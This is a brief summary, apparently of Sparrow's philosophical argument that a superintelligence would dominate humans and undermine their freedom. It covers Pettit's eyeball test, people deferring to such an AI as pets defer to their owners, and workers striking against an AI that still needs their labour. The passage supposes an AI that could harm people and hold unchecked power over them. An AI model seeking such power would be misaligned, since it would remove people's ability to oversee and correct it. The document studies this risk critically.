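Some researchers hope to build an AI that would never want to harm people. Sparrow thinks this wouldn't be enough, because the AI could still harm them if it did want to. It would have to be incapable of wanting to, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Permanently fixing its motives would also be dangerous if it was wrong about people's interests. He acknowledges that a perfectly reliable AI of this kind is a hard case for ordinary ideas about freedom. Many people might reasonably prefer life under such an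 AI to life under a government that they could vote out but that often failed them.

Sparrow also uses Pettit's eyeball test, which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. He expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence and to spend their lives trying to please it, as cats and dogs try to please their owners. He allows that people might sometimes be right to accept living this way, but thinks the risk is a strong reason to stop research that could lead to superintelligence.

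Workers whom an AI still needed would have more power than pets, because they could go on strike. How much they could win by striking would depend on how long they could feed themselves without the AI and how long it could operate without their work.
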